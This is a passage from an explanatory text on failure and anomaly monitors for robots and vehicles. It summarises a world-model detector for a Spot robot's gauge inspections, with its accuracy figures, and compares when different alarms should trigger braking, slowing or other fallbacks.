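*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector for known failures with a test for new conditions. The robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, reads gauges in buildings and at industrial sites. Known failures include a partly hidden gauge or a poor viewing angle, which can lead to a wrong reading. The new conditions are glare, shadows and blur, which prevent a reading. The known failures are more dangerous here, because a wrong reading can hide a fault in the equipment.

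The detector has two world models of the kind that monitored the cable-handling robot. Ho and colleagues trained one on 14 videos of successful inspections and the other on 14 of failed inspections. A video's score under each model is its largest prediction error. They set the two score thresholds using another 45 successful and 37 failed videos. The detector classifies a video as a success if it fits only the success model, as a known failure if it fits only the failure model, and as an anomaly if it fits neither.

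With the thresholds at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the detector was right on 41 of 45 successes, 34 of 37 known failures and 48 of 53 anomalies, or about 91% of each. At the 95th percentile, the figures fell to 76%, 89% and 77%. Higher thresholds make both models accept more videos, so the detector separates the classes less well. Ho and colleagues compared seven kinds of score on these test videos, so the accuracy of the best one is probably somewhat overstated. They don't claim a conformal guarantee, because they can't assume that the calibration and test videos are exchangeable.

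They also report that the detector recognised the outcome about 2 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer, in videos averaging ten seconds. But they measured this lead at the 95th percentile, where the detector was less accurate. On the robot, each classification took about three minutes, mainly because the models ran on a remote computer. That delay is usually acceptable for checking a gauge, but it is too long for a car in traffic.

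Separate classes let the robot respond differently to each one. After a success, the robot waits for its next command. After a known failure, it records the gauge and returns to it at the end of the round. If a distant gauge is blurred, it zooms in and tries again.

### Which response suits which alarm

The table compares the monitors by what they need and what they miss. The guarantees hold only under each method's own assumptions.

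| Alarm | Data needed | What the method limits | What it can miss | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign input | Normal examples | False alarms on single inputs | Errors on familiar inputs | Slow down and rely more on other sensors |
| Several possible labels | Labelled examples of every class | Sets that omit the true label | Foreign inputs that get one label | Look again or act on the most cautious label |
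| High danger score, calibrated on failures | Recorded or simulated failures | Missed failures of the same kind | New kinds of failure | Use the manoeuvre prepared for that failure |
| Predicted collision | Accurate positions of the vehicle and obstacles | Average share of predictions that are too optimistic | Obstacles with a wrong or missing position | Brake or steer away at once |
| Known failure or anomaly | Videos of successes and failures | Nothing proven in the gauge study | Cases that resemble a success | Apply the remedy for that failure, or collect a better image |

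How the vehicle should respond to an alarm depends on how often alarms precede failures and how risky the response is. Suppose hard braking causes a rear-end crash once in 10,000 uses. If the crashes it causes and prevents are equally severe, braking hard at every alarm makes sense only if it prevents more than one crash per 10,000 alarms. With a collision predictor that has a precision of 59%, it would probably prevent far more than that. With an input monitor that reacts to unfamiliar road signs, it may not prevent enough, but easing off the accelerator carries so little risk that a much weaker warning can justify it.

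Sinha and colleagues warn that a fallback can create new hazards. A drone that lands because its camera has become unreliable might come down on a busy road, and a car that stops in a motorway lane is also a hazard. The fallback should therefore depend as little as possible on the component that triggered the alarm.

An input monitor and a collision predictor could compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. In the rainy braking run, the input alarm would make the car slow down and measure distance with radar instead of the camera. The collision predictor would then have a usable distance and could trigger hard braking if the margin ran out. None of these studies tests that combination.
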